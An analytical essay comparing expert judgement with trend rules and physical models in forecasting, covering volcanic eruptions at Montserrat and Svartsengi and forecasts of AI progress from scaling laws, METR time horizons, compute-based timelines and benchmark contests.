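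*Risk assessment case history* (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015) describes the routine that followed. A committee met about every six months and reviewed the observatory's data, computer models of the flows and the history of similar volcanoes. Its members then gave probabilities for 10 to 30 scenarios over the next year, which were used to simulate likely deaths. For example, their combined probability that the first significant development within a year would be new lava was 34 percent, with a range from 6 to 66. The probabilities applied only until something important changed, when the committee had to start again.

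Aspinall scored 110 of these forecasts, and 84 had a better Brier score than an "uninformed" baseline. Of the 75 forecasts that mattered most for people's lives, 61 beat the baseline, which is 81 percent, although both publications print 83 percent. Some of the other 14 concerned important life-threatening scenarios, and he took this as a sign that the experts had been cautious.

That record of wins is weaker evidence than it looks. Aspinall's slides define the baseline's score as $\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$, where $\bar{o}$ is how often the event usually happens. For a hazard that occurs one year in ten, this is 0.09. A committee that always answered "10 percent" would score 0.01 in each quiet year. If each forecast was compared separately, the committee would beat the baseline nine years in ten without knowing the volcano's current state. The average gain would be better evidence than the number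 of wins. The forecasts also came from one volcano, many of them from the same meetings, and the score does not compare Cooke's weights with a plain average of the experts.

The committee's record still has practical value. Aspinall and Wadge report that no hazard surprised the scientists or exceeded the range of their scenarios, and that the volcano killed nobody after June 1997. The authorities also helped prevent deaths by keeping people out of dangerous areas.

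Experts can also supply the links in a model and let a computer update the result, as in the Bayesian combination of a flood model with a forecaster's alarm. Aspinall's network for Montserrat put the chance of a restart at 23 percent with no observations entered. Swelling at depth and high gas output raised it to 42 percent, and low-frequency earthquakes raised it to 63 percent. A similar network for the Greek island of Santorini, which showed signs of unrest in 2012, gave a 30 percent chance of an eruption, and none followed. Researchers still use Cooke's method in the region. Bevilacqua, de’ Michieli Vitturi and colleagues, in *The Kolumbo Volcanic Field, Greece*, asked 15 specialists 64 questions about an undersea volcano in the Aegean.

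### Counting magma in Iceland

Iceland's Reykjanes peninsula offers a physical threshold instead. Magma collects four to five kilometres beneath Svartsengi, near the town of Grindavík, until it breaks out sideways and forces open a vertical crack called a dike, which may reach the surface. Scientists at the Icelandic Meteorological Office estimate the volume from the rise of the ground, which GPS stations and satellite radar measure. Directly above a small magma body at depth $d$, the uplift is

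$$u = \frac{(1-\nu)\,\Delta V}{\pi d^2}$$

where $\Delta V$ is the added volume and $\nu$, about 0.25, describes how the rock deforms. Ten million cubic metres at four kilometres raises the ground by 15 centimetres. If the true depth is five kilometres, the same uplift means nearly 16 million. This error mostly cancels when the office compares one volume with another from the same model.

Parks, Drouin and colleagues (2025), in *2023–2024 inflation-deflation cycles at Svartsengi and repeated dike injections and eruptions*, explain the forecasting rule. When magma escapes, the ground sinks, and the team expects the next event once the store has regained what it lost. They tried three ways of counting the refill, which differ mainly in how they treat magma that flows in or out while an eruption is still going on. These are the forecasts and the outcomes, with volumes in millions of cubic metres:

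| Date of forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February 2024 | Volume back to about 9, the January level; eruption possible at any time | Eruption on 8 February |
| Late February 2024 | Range of 8 to 13 reached from 27 February | Dike on 2 March without an eruption; eruption on 16 March |
| May 2024 | Eruption after a refill of about 6.9 | Eruption on 29 May, after about 6 |
| Summer 2024 | Refill of about 15 complete by 9 August | Eruption on 22 August |
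| Autumn 2024 | Lower limit reached on 23 November | Eruption on 20 November |
| 21 February 2025 | Volume back to the November level; eruption possible within days or weeks | Eruption on 1 April |
| September 2025 | Between 11 and 23, from 27 September to about 18 December | No eruption by 24 November 2026 |

The early successes were forecasts published before the events. Iceland Monitor's *Magma accumulation has reached the same level as January 14* (2024) reported the warning three days before the February eruption, and The Watchers' *Magma volume under Svartsengi approaches eruption threshold, Iceland* (2024) gave the threshold range of 8 to 13 million cubic metres four days before the March dike. But a forecast that an eruption may start "at any time" once magma reaches a threshold has no end date, so only an eruption that comes too early can prove it wrong.

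A fairer test of the magma forecast is to compare it with a simple rule that ignores magma. The rule assumes that each quiet interval, counted from the end of the last eruption, lasts as long as the one before. It would have placed the August 2024 eruption 40 days too early, compared with 13 days too early for the magma forecast. It would have placed the November eruption 15 days too early, while the magma forecast was at least 3 days late. In February 2025 both methods pointed to the same few days, more than five weeks too early. Using magma volume therefore improved the forecasts, but this advantage rests on two eruptions.

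The forecast of September 2025 was the first in the table with an end date, and it failed. Iceland Monitor's *Increased likelihood of eruption starting tomorrow* (2025) reported that the forecast assumed a steady flow of magma. The flow slowed, and the volume passed 23 million cubic metres only in March 2026, as The Watchers' *Magma accumulation beneath Svartsengi now largest since eruption sequence began, Iceland* (2026) reported. It reached about 29 million by mid-August, according to the Icelandic Meteorological Office's *Situation on the Reykjanes Peninsula* (2026). The two figures imply an inflow of just under half a cubic metre per second, less than a fifth of the slowest rate that Parks and colleagues give for the period up to January 2025. The rule was not based on any record of how the rock behaves when it fills so slowly.

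The threshold had already risen before that. *2025 diking events and eruptions within the Svartsengi volcanic system, Iceland* (Parks, Drouin and colleagues, 2026) puts the refill before each of the last five events at 17 to 23 million cubic metres, well above the refills before the early events. The 2025 paper suggests that old pathways had begun to solidify, so magma needed more pressure to break out. The office now uses whichever counting method gives the earliest date, which is safer for a town but causes more false alarms. It also uses earthquakes, borehole pressure and sudden ground movement to detect rising dikes, and these signals have given between 21 minutes and 4 hours 37 minutes of warning.

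Between November 2023 and May 2024, the Icelandic scientists held twelve elicitations, each asking 5 to 11 experts for the probability of an eruption within various periods. Scoring those answers against the volume rule would be the most direct comparison of the two methods, but the experts relied heavily on the volume estimates, so both would often be wrong at the same time.

### Too few eruptions to choose

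If two forecasting methods are equally good, a given one will still beat the other on at least seven of ten eruptions 17 percent of the time. A method that truly wins 70 percent of the time needs about 25 independent eruptions before its lead reaches two standard errors. Even the Svartsengi system, which erupts exceptionally often, has produced only nine eruptions in three years, and its behaviour changed during that time. A handful of eruptions at any single volcano therefore cannot rank the methods.

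One way to deal with the rarity of events is to learn more from each crisis. *Stochastic Modeling of Past Volcanic Crises* treats what happened as one draw from the possible outcomes, and describes a reanalysis of the 1976 Guadeloupe crisis done this way. This helps officials learn from near misses, but it cannot settle which forecasting model is best, because a model generates the outcomes that did not happen.

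Pooling records across volcanoes gives forecasters real outcomes to work from. If 30 percent of comparable dikes elsewhere reached the surface, and an analyst gives that record the weight of ten local cases, the forecast for Svartsengi would start at 30 percent. After 9 eruptions from 11 dikes it would be $(3+9)/(10+11)$, or 57 percent, and it would keep moving towards the local rate as cases accumulate. Experts whose forecasts are no more accurate than this method's add nothing to the record.

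A pooled test would also need something like CSEP's archive, with each probability stored before the outcome and a fixed rule for what counts as an eruption. It could include elicitations from Montserrat, Greece and Iceland, and show whether Cooke's weights beat equal ones and whether thresholds beat the length of past intervals. One practical obstacle, which Aspinall lists, is writing questions that stay relevant all year. The other is that volcanoes differ. Montserrat's sticky lava piles up into a dome that collapses, while Iceland's flows from long cracks, so a method could score best on average without suiting either. Grouping volcanoes by type would reduce that risk but leave fewer eruptions in each group.

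## What AI forecasting uses in place of physical laws

Forecasts of AI progress cover months or years, but they involve the same choice between models and judgement as forecasts of storms. A weather model works because its equations stay the same and fresh measurements correct it every few hours. AI forecasters have a fitted rule for an AI model's error at predicting text, which holds well while developers keep training models in the same way. They have no comparable rule for what a model with a given error can do, or for how much it will change the economy.

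| Part of a weather forecast | Nearest counterpart for AI progress |
|---|---|
| Equations of air motion | Scaling laws, which are curves fitted to past training runs |
| Measured starting state | Training compute and test scores of the newest models |
| Fresh observations every few hours | A handful of leading models a year |
| Corrections learned from thousands of past forecasts | Almost none, since few long-range forecasts have come due |

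A scaling law is more like the formula for aftershocks than Newton's second law. Its shape recurs from case to case, but researchers have to estimate its constants from data each time.

### Scaling laws

A language model first learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large collection of text. Developers call this stage pretraining. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how they score it on text that the model has not seen. They look up the probability $p_i$ that the model gave to each actual token, take the negative natural logarithm and average:

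$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

A language model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative natural log of the probabilities it gave to the correct tokens. Lower is better. If a model gave three correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.4, its loss is about 1.0.

In 2020 the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the loss falls as a power of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. With a floor added for the part of text that no model can predict, the law is

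$$L(C) = L_\infty + a\,C^{-b}$$

where $C$ is compute, $L_\infty$ is the floor and the second term is the reducible loss. If $b$ is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or 0.89, a cut of about 11 percent. Halving it takes about a million times the compute.

Suppose the loss is 1.0 and the floor is 0.5. Ten times the compute brings the loss to 0.946, a hundred times to 0.897 and a thousand times to 0.854. Each tenfold increase reduces the loss by a little less than the one before, so if compute grows at a steady rate, the loss should fall more and more slowly.

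OpenAI used such a curve to forecast GPT-4's performance before finishing the model. According to its 2023 technical report, the company trained small models by the same method, with as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute, and extended the curve through their results. The prediction closely matched GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of the training data. OpenAI also predicted how many short programming problems GPT-4 would solve. But larger models had been doing worse on a test of judging whether a bet was wise given the odds, regardless of how it turned out, and GPT-4 reversed that trend.

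The curve can also shift when developers find a better way to train models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed a model four times its size that had used about the same compute, because they had trained Chinchilla on far more text. A forecaster who had fitted the curve to models trained the older way would have predicted too high a loss for Chinchilla. The equations of motion for air do not change in this way.

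### Extending the trend in task length

Forecasters who care about abilities more than loss often extend a measured trend instead. The best-known one comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model would complete half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results, which is equivalent to

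$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/H)^k}$$

where $t$ is the human time, $H$ is the horizon and $k$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of one hour and $k = 1$, the model would complete 80 percent of 15-minute tasks and 20 percent of four-hour ones. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model works. AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

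If the horizon doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it is

$$H(t) = H_0\,2^{t/d}$$

A one-hour horizon grows to about 6 hours in 18 months if it doubles every seven months, and to about 23 hours if it doubles every four. Small differences in the growth rate therefore change the forecast a lot, as small differences in the reproduction number do for an epidemic.

METR's own estimates differ by about that much. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. The 131-day estimate has a 95 percent interval of 107 to 161 days, which alone would spread the 18-month forecast from 11 to 35 hours. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. METR's previous set gave a doubling time since 2023 of 165 days, rather than 131.

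These forecasts soon became hard to check. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729. From there, the three doubling times imply horizons of 19, 37 and 92 hours a year later. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so they could not be used to tell which doubling time was right. Only 31 of the tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and relied on estimates for the rest.

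METR has since tried to raise that ceiling. The newest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which Newsroom America summarises in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update includes much longer tasks, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. It also includes work that requires judgement, on which models did worse. AI models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

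### From computing power to a date

Compute-based models try to forecast when a capability will arrive by comparing the compute it needs with the compute developers can afford. The most influential one comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She asked when developers could train transformative AI, meaning AI that could speed up world economic growth about tenfold.

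| Input | Cotra's assumption | Measured or judged |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed with 2020 methods | A very wide range, from six comparisons with brains, evolution and neural networks | Judged |
| Weight on each comparison | 5 to 30 percent | Judged |
| Operations per dollar | Double every 2.5 years | Measured, then extended |
| Savings from better algorithms | Compute needed halves every two to three years | Partly measured, then extended by judgement |
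| Spending on the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025, then doubling every two years up to a limit | Judged |

The comparisons with biology start from rough estimates. If a brain performs $10^{15}$ operations a second, it performs $10^{24}$ in its first billion seconds, or by about age 32. Cotra estimated about $10^{41}$ operations for the whole of evolution. Estimates based on how neural networks learn fall between these two figures.

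The date follows from how many doublings separate the affordable compute $A$ from the requirement $R$. If $g$ is the number of doublings a year,

$$T = 2025 + \frac{\log_2(R/A)}{g}$$

In round numbers close to Cotra's, a billion dollars buys $4\times10^{26}$ operations in 2025. With better algorithms, these do as much as $1.6\times10^{27}$ operations would with 2020 methods. Spending, hardware and algorithms then add 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 doublings a year. A requirement of $10^{33}$ operations is met in about 2040, and one a thousand times larger in about 2047. Cotra's median was around 2050, and in 2022 she brought it forward to about 2040.

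A wrong growth rate can distort a forecast as much as a wrong guess about the brain. In 2024, researchers at the institute Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. Using that rate in the example from 2020 onward moves the forecast date from 2040 to about 2031 without changing the requirement.

Later models also include AI's effect on its own development. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy models AI taking over a growing share of research, which speeds up progress in chips and algorithms. Forecasters must therefore also judge how much more compute it takes to automate all mental work than to automate the easiest fifth of it. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa cut a more elaborate successor, the AI Futures model, down to eight parameters, which makes the judgements easier to inspect but not more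 accurate. His version forecasts that 99 percent of AI research and development will be automated in about 2032, according to METR's *Notes*.

### Objections and replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected in 2021 that the number of operations a brain uses is little guide to how many a machine needs, because the two use them so differently. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that the comparisons are meant to bound the date, not pinpoint it. This is a reasonable defence, but the bounds are loose. In the example above, the gap between $10^{24}$ and $10^{41}$ operations corresponds to 43 years.

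Another dispute concerns trend lines that bend upwards. One version of the forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, made each doubling of the time horizon 10 percent shorter than the last. If the first takes $d$ months, infinitely many doublings take

$$d\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = 10d$$

If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whether it starts at one minute or one hour. A critic writing as titotal pointed out in 2025 that the forecast therefore depended mostly on the assumed curve. The forecasters replied that a machine better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so a plain exponential must eventually be too slow. That argument supports faster-than-exponential growth at some point, but not the 10 percent figure or the assumption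 that such growth starts now.

The measured savings from better algorithms are also open to question, because some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that saves 10 percent in a small run but a factor of four in one 100,000 times larger. Counting all of that gain as algorithmic progress would overstate what researchers could achieve without more compute. Davidson thinks the error is small if companies measure their algorithms every few months at current scale, as he guesses they do, and he asks them to publish the data.

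### From loss to useful work

Getting from compute to real-world effects takes three steps, and the first, from compute to loss, is the most predictable. But the loss also depends on the text used for testing. *Paloma* (2023) tested models on many kinds of writing. Models trained only on web text did badly on some other kinds, and their loss on those did not always fall as training went on.

The second link, from loss to abilities, is weaker. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that progress in pretraining is the key to understanding advances in AI, and the company's record shows abilities rising as loss falls. But Yudkowsky commented on OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

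A small, smooth improvement in prediction can look like a sudden new ability, partly because a long task consists of many small steps. If a model gets each of 100 steps right 99 percent of the time and cannot correct its mistakes, it finishes the task 37 percent of the time. At 99.5 percent it finishes 61 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent, 90 percent. To predict such a jump, a forecaster would need to know the number of steps and how well the model corrects errors.

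Loss also leaves out everything developers do after pretraining, such as using reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, to teach it to solve science problems and write code. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), now chief science officer at Anthropic, lists this among the drawbacks of using loss to set limits on AI development. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, for example, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

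In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that models anyone can download improved on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, even with loss held fixed. Their scores rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best such models, with an interval of 35 to 75 percent. So a perfect forecast of loss might account for only about half of the growth in scores. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' private models.

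A model's score also depends on how much compute it uses while answering. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, notes that some models keep improving when they get more compute per task than they ever had in training.

The link between benchmark scores and useful work is the least predictable. METR found in March 2026 that maintainers of software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. A model that scores 60 percent might therefore produce acceptable work on only 30 percent of the problems, and nobody knows whether the rejection rate will be the same for the next model.

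Revenue is a more direct measure of use, but its trend can also be misleading. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) reports that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Yet OpenAI's revenue had been growing steadily at 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's at about 10-fold. If one company earns 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year while another earns 1 and grows 10-fold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up.

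### The break of 2026

Pachocki's article reported the loss of 13 models OpenAI trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of the company's code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Anyone who had extended the old line in January 2026 would have expected about a seventh of the progress that followed.

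GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Reaching that range from 0.76 would take five or six months at the new rate, compared with about three years at the old one. These estimates assume the new rate will hold, and the link between that range and new abilities is Pachocki's judgement.

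A scaling law could explain the break only with a very large increase in compute or a much better training method. Suppose the reducible loss was 0.5 at the start of the year. A fall of 0.156 would then take about 1,800 times the compute with an exponent of 0.05, or 12 times with an exponent of 0.15. Estimates of the exponent depend on the floor the forecaster assumes, because the same fall is a larger share of the reducible loss when the floor is higher. Raschka would like to see the chart redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would show whether OpenAI had moved further along an old curve or found a better one.

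One explanation for the fall in loss is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. This fits the data, since GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss nearly three years apart. If this explanation is right, the fall should slow once the backlog is used up, whereas it should continue if AI systems are speeding up the research. The loss of the next few models would distinguish between these explanations better than any further analysis of the current models.

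The measurement may also exaggerate the change. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out sample is small. GPT-4o also divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4. If a passage has 100 tokens with an average loss of 0.9, its total loss is 90. A newer model that divides the passage into 90 tokens and predicts it equally well has a loss of 1.0 per token, so it looks worse. If uncorrected, this change would hide progress in 2024 and make the old line too flat, but it would not explain the steep fall since February 2026.

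Epoch AI's index and METR's own index of capabilities show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR offered a hypothesis on 5 December. Models may differ in how well they use a long answer, which loss does not measure because it scores one token at a time. For now, extending the loss curve gives a different forecast for 2027 than extending the benchmark trend.

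### Faster progress at Anthropic

The other sign of acceleration comes from a competitor, Anthropic. After eleven weeks with access to the company's internal data, METR staff concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the main estimate at 1.9 times, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 with other analysis choices and drops to 1.4 when models from all developers are included.

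METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can only partly check the main estimate and can barely check the 80 percent guess. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic had been more cautious in public, describing the speed-up in August as "not yet by a factor of 2", while METR calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version of the same report.

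The commentator nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which it had trained to work through problems at length before answering. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025. Anthropic could have been making the same one-off gain later, in which case one would expect the lower figure for all developers together. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) finds that a single jump with a new, larger class of model, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits METR's chart quite well, though this still leaves some acceleration to explain.

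In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra works out what a doubling would imply if AI is the cause. Progress comes from more compute and from better software. If the two had contributed equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast to double the total. If software had contributed twice as much as compute, the factor is 2.5. Cotra then assumes that software progress depends equally on researchers' labour $W$ and on compute for experiments $E$:

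$$\text{software progress} \propto W^{1/2}E^{1/2}$$

Tripling software progress with the same experiments therefore takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up, she estimates a factor of 4 to 9, which she raises to about 10 because easy discoveries run out faster when research moves faster. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

The answer depends heavily on the exponents, which are a judgement. A software speed-up of 2.5 times implies 6 times the labour if the exponent on labour is 0.5, about 4 times if it is 0.7, and about 21 times if it is 0.3. Cotra's further claim, that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, also requires each gain in AI to speed up the next, which a shortage of compute for experiments could prevent. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR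 found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

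## How forecasts of AI progress have scored against trend lines

Enough forecasts of AI progress have now resolved to compare them with simple trend lines. On benchmark scores, forecasts were far too low in 2021 and 2022, close in 2025 and mostly too low again in 2026. Trend lines would have corrected some of those misses but overshot on other questions. Only one contest scored its forecasters against a trend, so for the others the trend line has to be reconstructed from figures available at the time.

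### The first benchmark contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks over the next four years. In *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), he compared their forecasts for 30 June 2022 with the results. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they expected 12.7 percent and the best model scored 50.3 percent. On MMLU, a test of school and university subjects, they expected 57.1 percent and the best model scored about 68 percent. Both results fell far into the upper tails of the forecast distributions.

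The forecasters had no trend line to use for MATH, because the benchmark was new and the best score so far was 6.9 percent. The only simple rule available was to predict no change, which would have missed by 43 points, while the forecasters missed by 38. A commenter on Steinhardt's post suggested looking at how fast scores rise on other new benchmarks. The best score on one of them, Lambada, had risen from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year, and predicting the same rise for MATH would have been almost exactly right. But the commenter picked that example after seeing the MATH result.

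The model that scored 50.3 percent came out on the day the question closed, so the forecasts would have looked more accurate if the question had closed a day earlier. The forecasters were not unusually cautious. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, and its forecast for 2026 gave only about a 25 percent chance of a score above 50.3 percent.

By July 2022 a trend line for MATH existed, and it would have done worse than people. Since a score cannot pass 100 percent, the line should follow the odds, which are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. If the odds grow by a factor $g$ each year, a score of $s_0$ becomes $s_t$ after $t$ years:

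$$\frac{s_t}{1-s_t} = \frac{s_0}{1-s_0}\,g^{\,t}$$

The odds of a correct answer on MATH had risen nearly 14-fold in under a year, from 0.074 to 1.01. Another 14-fold rise would have taken the score to 93 percent by June 2023, but it reached only 69.6 percent. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) found that his July 2022 forecasts had been slightly too high for MATH and slightly too low for MMLU, and that the Metaculus crowd had done a little better. He had listed the changes that might raise the MATH score and guessed what each would add, which kept him from extrapolating a one-off jump.

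Forecasters sometimes expected too much progress. In the first year of Steinhardt's contest, progress on adversarial CIFAR-10, which uses pictures altered to fool an image classifier, was slower than they predicted. Open Philanthropy's 2023 analysis of a Metaculus tournament on AI cited an earlier study of 64 questions that found weak evidence of a bias towards expecting progress too soon. In the tournament, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers by then, and the crowd only narrowly beat chance, according to Open Philanthropy. Most of the tournament's questions came due before or just after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

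### A tournament with a trend line

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. It asked 169 domain experts and superforecasters 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and 38 have now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had put on what eventually happened in AI:

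| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI progress surprised the experts less than the superforecasters, though neither group forecast it well. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both were less accurate than a rule that predicted no change and a rule that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have been more accurate than the no-change rule, but it was not more accurate than the trend rule.

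That is the best evidence for trend lines in these contests, but it is weak evidence about AI. The institute explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. A rule that predicts no change must have failed badly on the AI benchmarks, but pooling those questions with ones about bioweapons and carbon capture hides this.

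The forecasters who underestimated AI progress also overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts predicted 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. They expected hydrogen made with renewable power to cost $4.50 and $3.50 a kilogram respectively, but it cost $7.50. One explanation is that forecasters who cannot tell which technologies will take off predict moderate progress for all of them. Similarly, MOS pulls temperature forecasts towards the usual value.

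### Benchmark scores in 2025

People did much better in the AI 2025 survey, which the website AI Digest ran around the turn of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 volunteers who predicted scores for the end of December 2025. The results include no trend baseline, but past growth on MATH provides a rough one. The odds on MATH rose from 0.074 in August 2021 to 2.29 in June 2023, a factor of 31 in 1.9 years, or about sixfold a year. A forecaster could have applied the same growth to each new benchmark. OSWorld, for example, stood at 24.5 percent, or odds of 0.32, so a sixfold rise would have given a forecast of 1.95, or 66 percent.

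| Benchmark | Start | People's median | Sixfold odds (reconstructed) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 94% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security competitions | 35% | 62% | 76% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 66% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 65% | 40.7% |

On average, the volunteers missed by 10 points, the sixfold rule by 12 and a forecast of no change by 30. The small gap between the volunteers and the rule means little, because a different starting benchmark would have given a different growth rate. On a fifth benchmark, RE-Bench, which scores machine-learning work relative to human experts, the volunteers predicted a rise from 0.61 to 1.1, and the actual score was 1.13.

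People beat the straight-line rule by a wide margin on FrontierMath. When OpenAI announced its o3 model, the best score on the benchmark jumped to 24 percent, from 2 percent about a month earlier. A straight line through those two scores would have passed 100 percent by spring. Forecasts made before the announcement had a median about 30 percent below the final score, and those made afterwards were about 10 percent too high. People therefore did better mostly because they did not project the jump forward.

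On Cybench, the trend line was more accurate than the volunteers' forecast. Epoch AI read their reasons and found that many had not extrapolated past scores. Others thought companies would hesitate to publish results suggesting that their models were good at hacking. This reasoning was plausible, but it made the forecast worse.

The volunteers' uncertainty about benchmarks was also about right. On average, 81 percent of their 80 percent ranges contained the result, although there were only five outcomes. But the volunteers were not typical experts. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

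Some of the boldest trend lines overshot in 2025. *AI 2027*, the scenario with the accelerating time-horizon curve, projected that models would reach 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025. Commenters in a forum thread begun by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, noted that month that the record was about 75 percent. By the end of the year it was still only 80.9 percent. The commenters also pointed out that the curve implied an 80 percent horizon (the length of task a model completes four times in five) of four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes in August.

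The scenario's creators were still good forecasters. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, three of the project's staff ranked 10th, 16th and 41st among 413 people in the survey. They did worst on the SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench questions, where they overestimated the pace of progress.

### Task lengths and coding tests in 2026

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of AI researchers, economists, industry staff and superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey wave that opened on 20 April 2026. Panelists predicted the longest 80 percent time horizon METR would have measured by the end of the year. The record at the time was 1.5 hours.

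METR's three published doubling times give the trend lines. There were 255 days left in the year, so with a doubling time of $d$ days the forecast is

$$1.5 \times 2^{255/d}\ \text{hours}$$

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | 80 percent horizon |
|---|---|
| Public, median | 3 hours |
| Experts, median | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters, median | 3.5 hours |
| Trend since 2019 (196 days) | 3.7 hours |
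| Trend since 2023 (131 days) | 5.8 hours |
| Trend since 2024 (89 days) | 10.9 hours |

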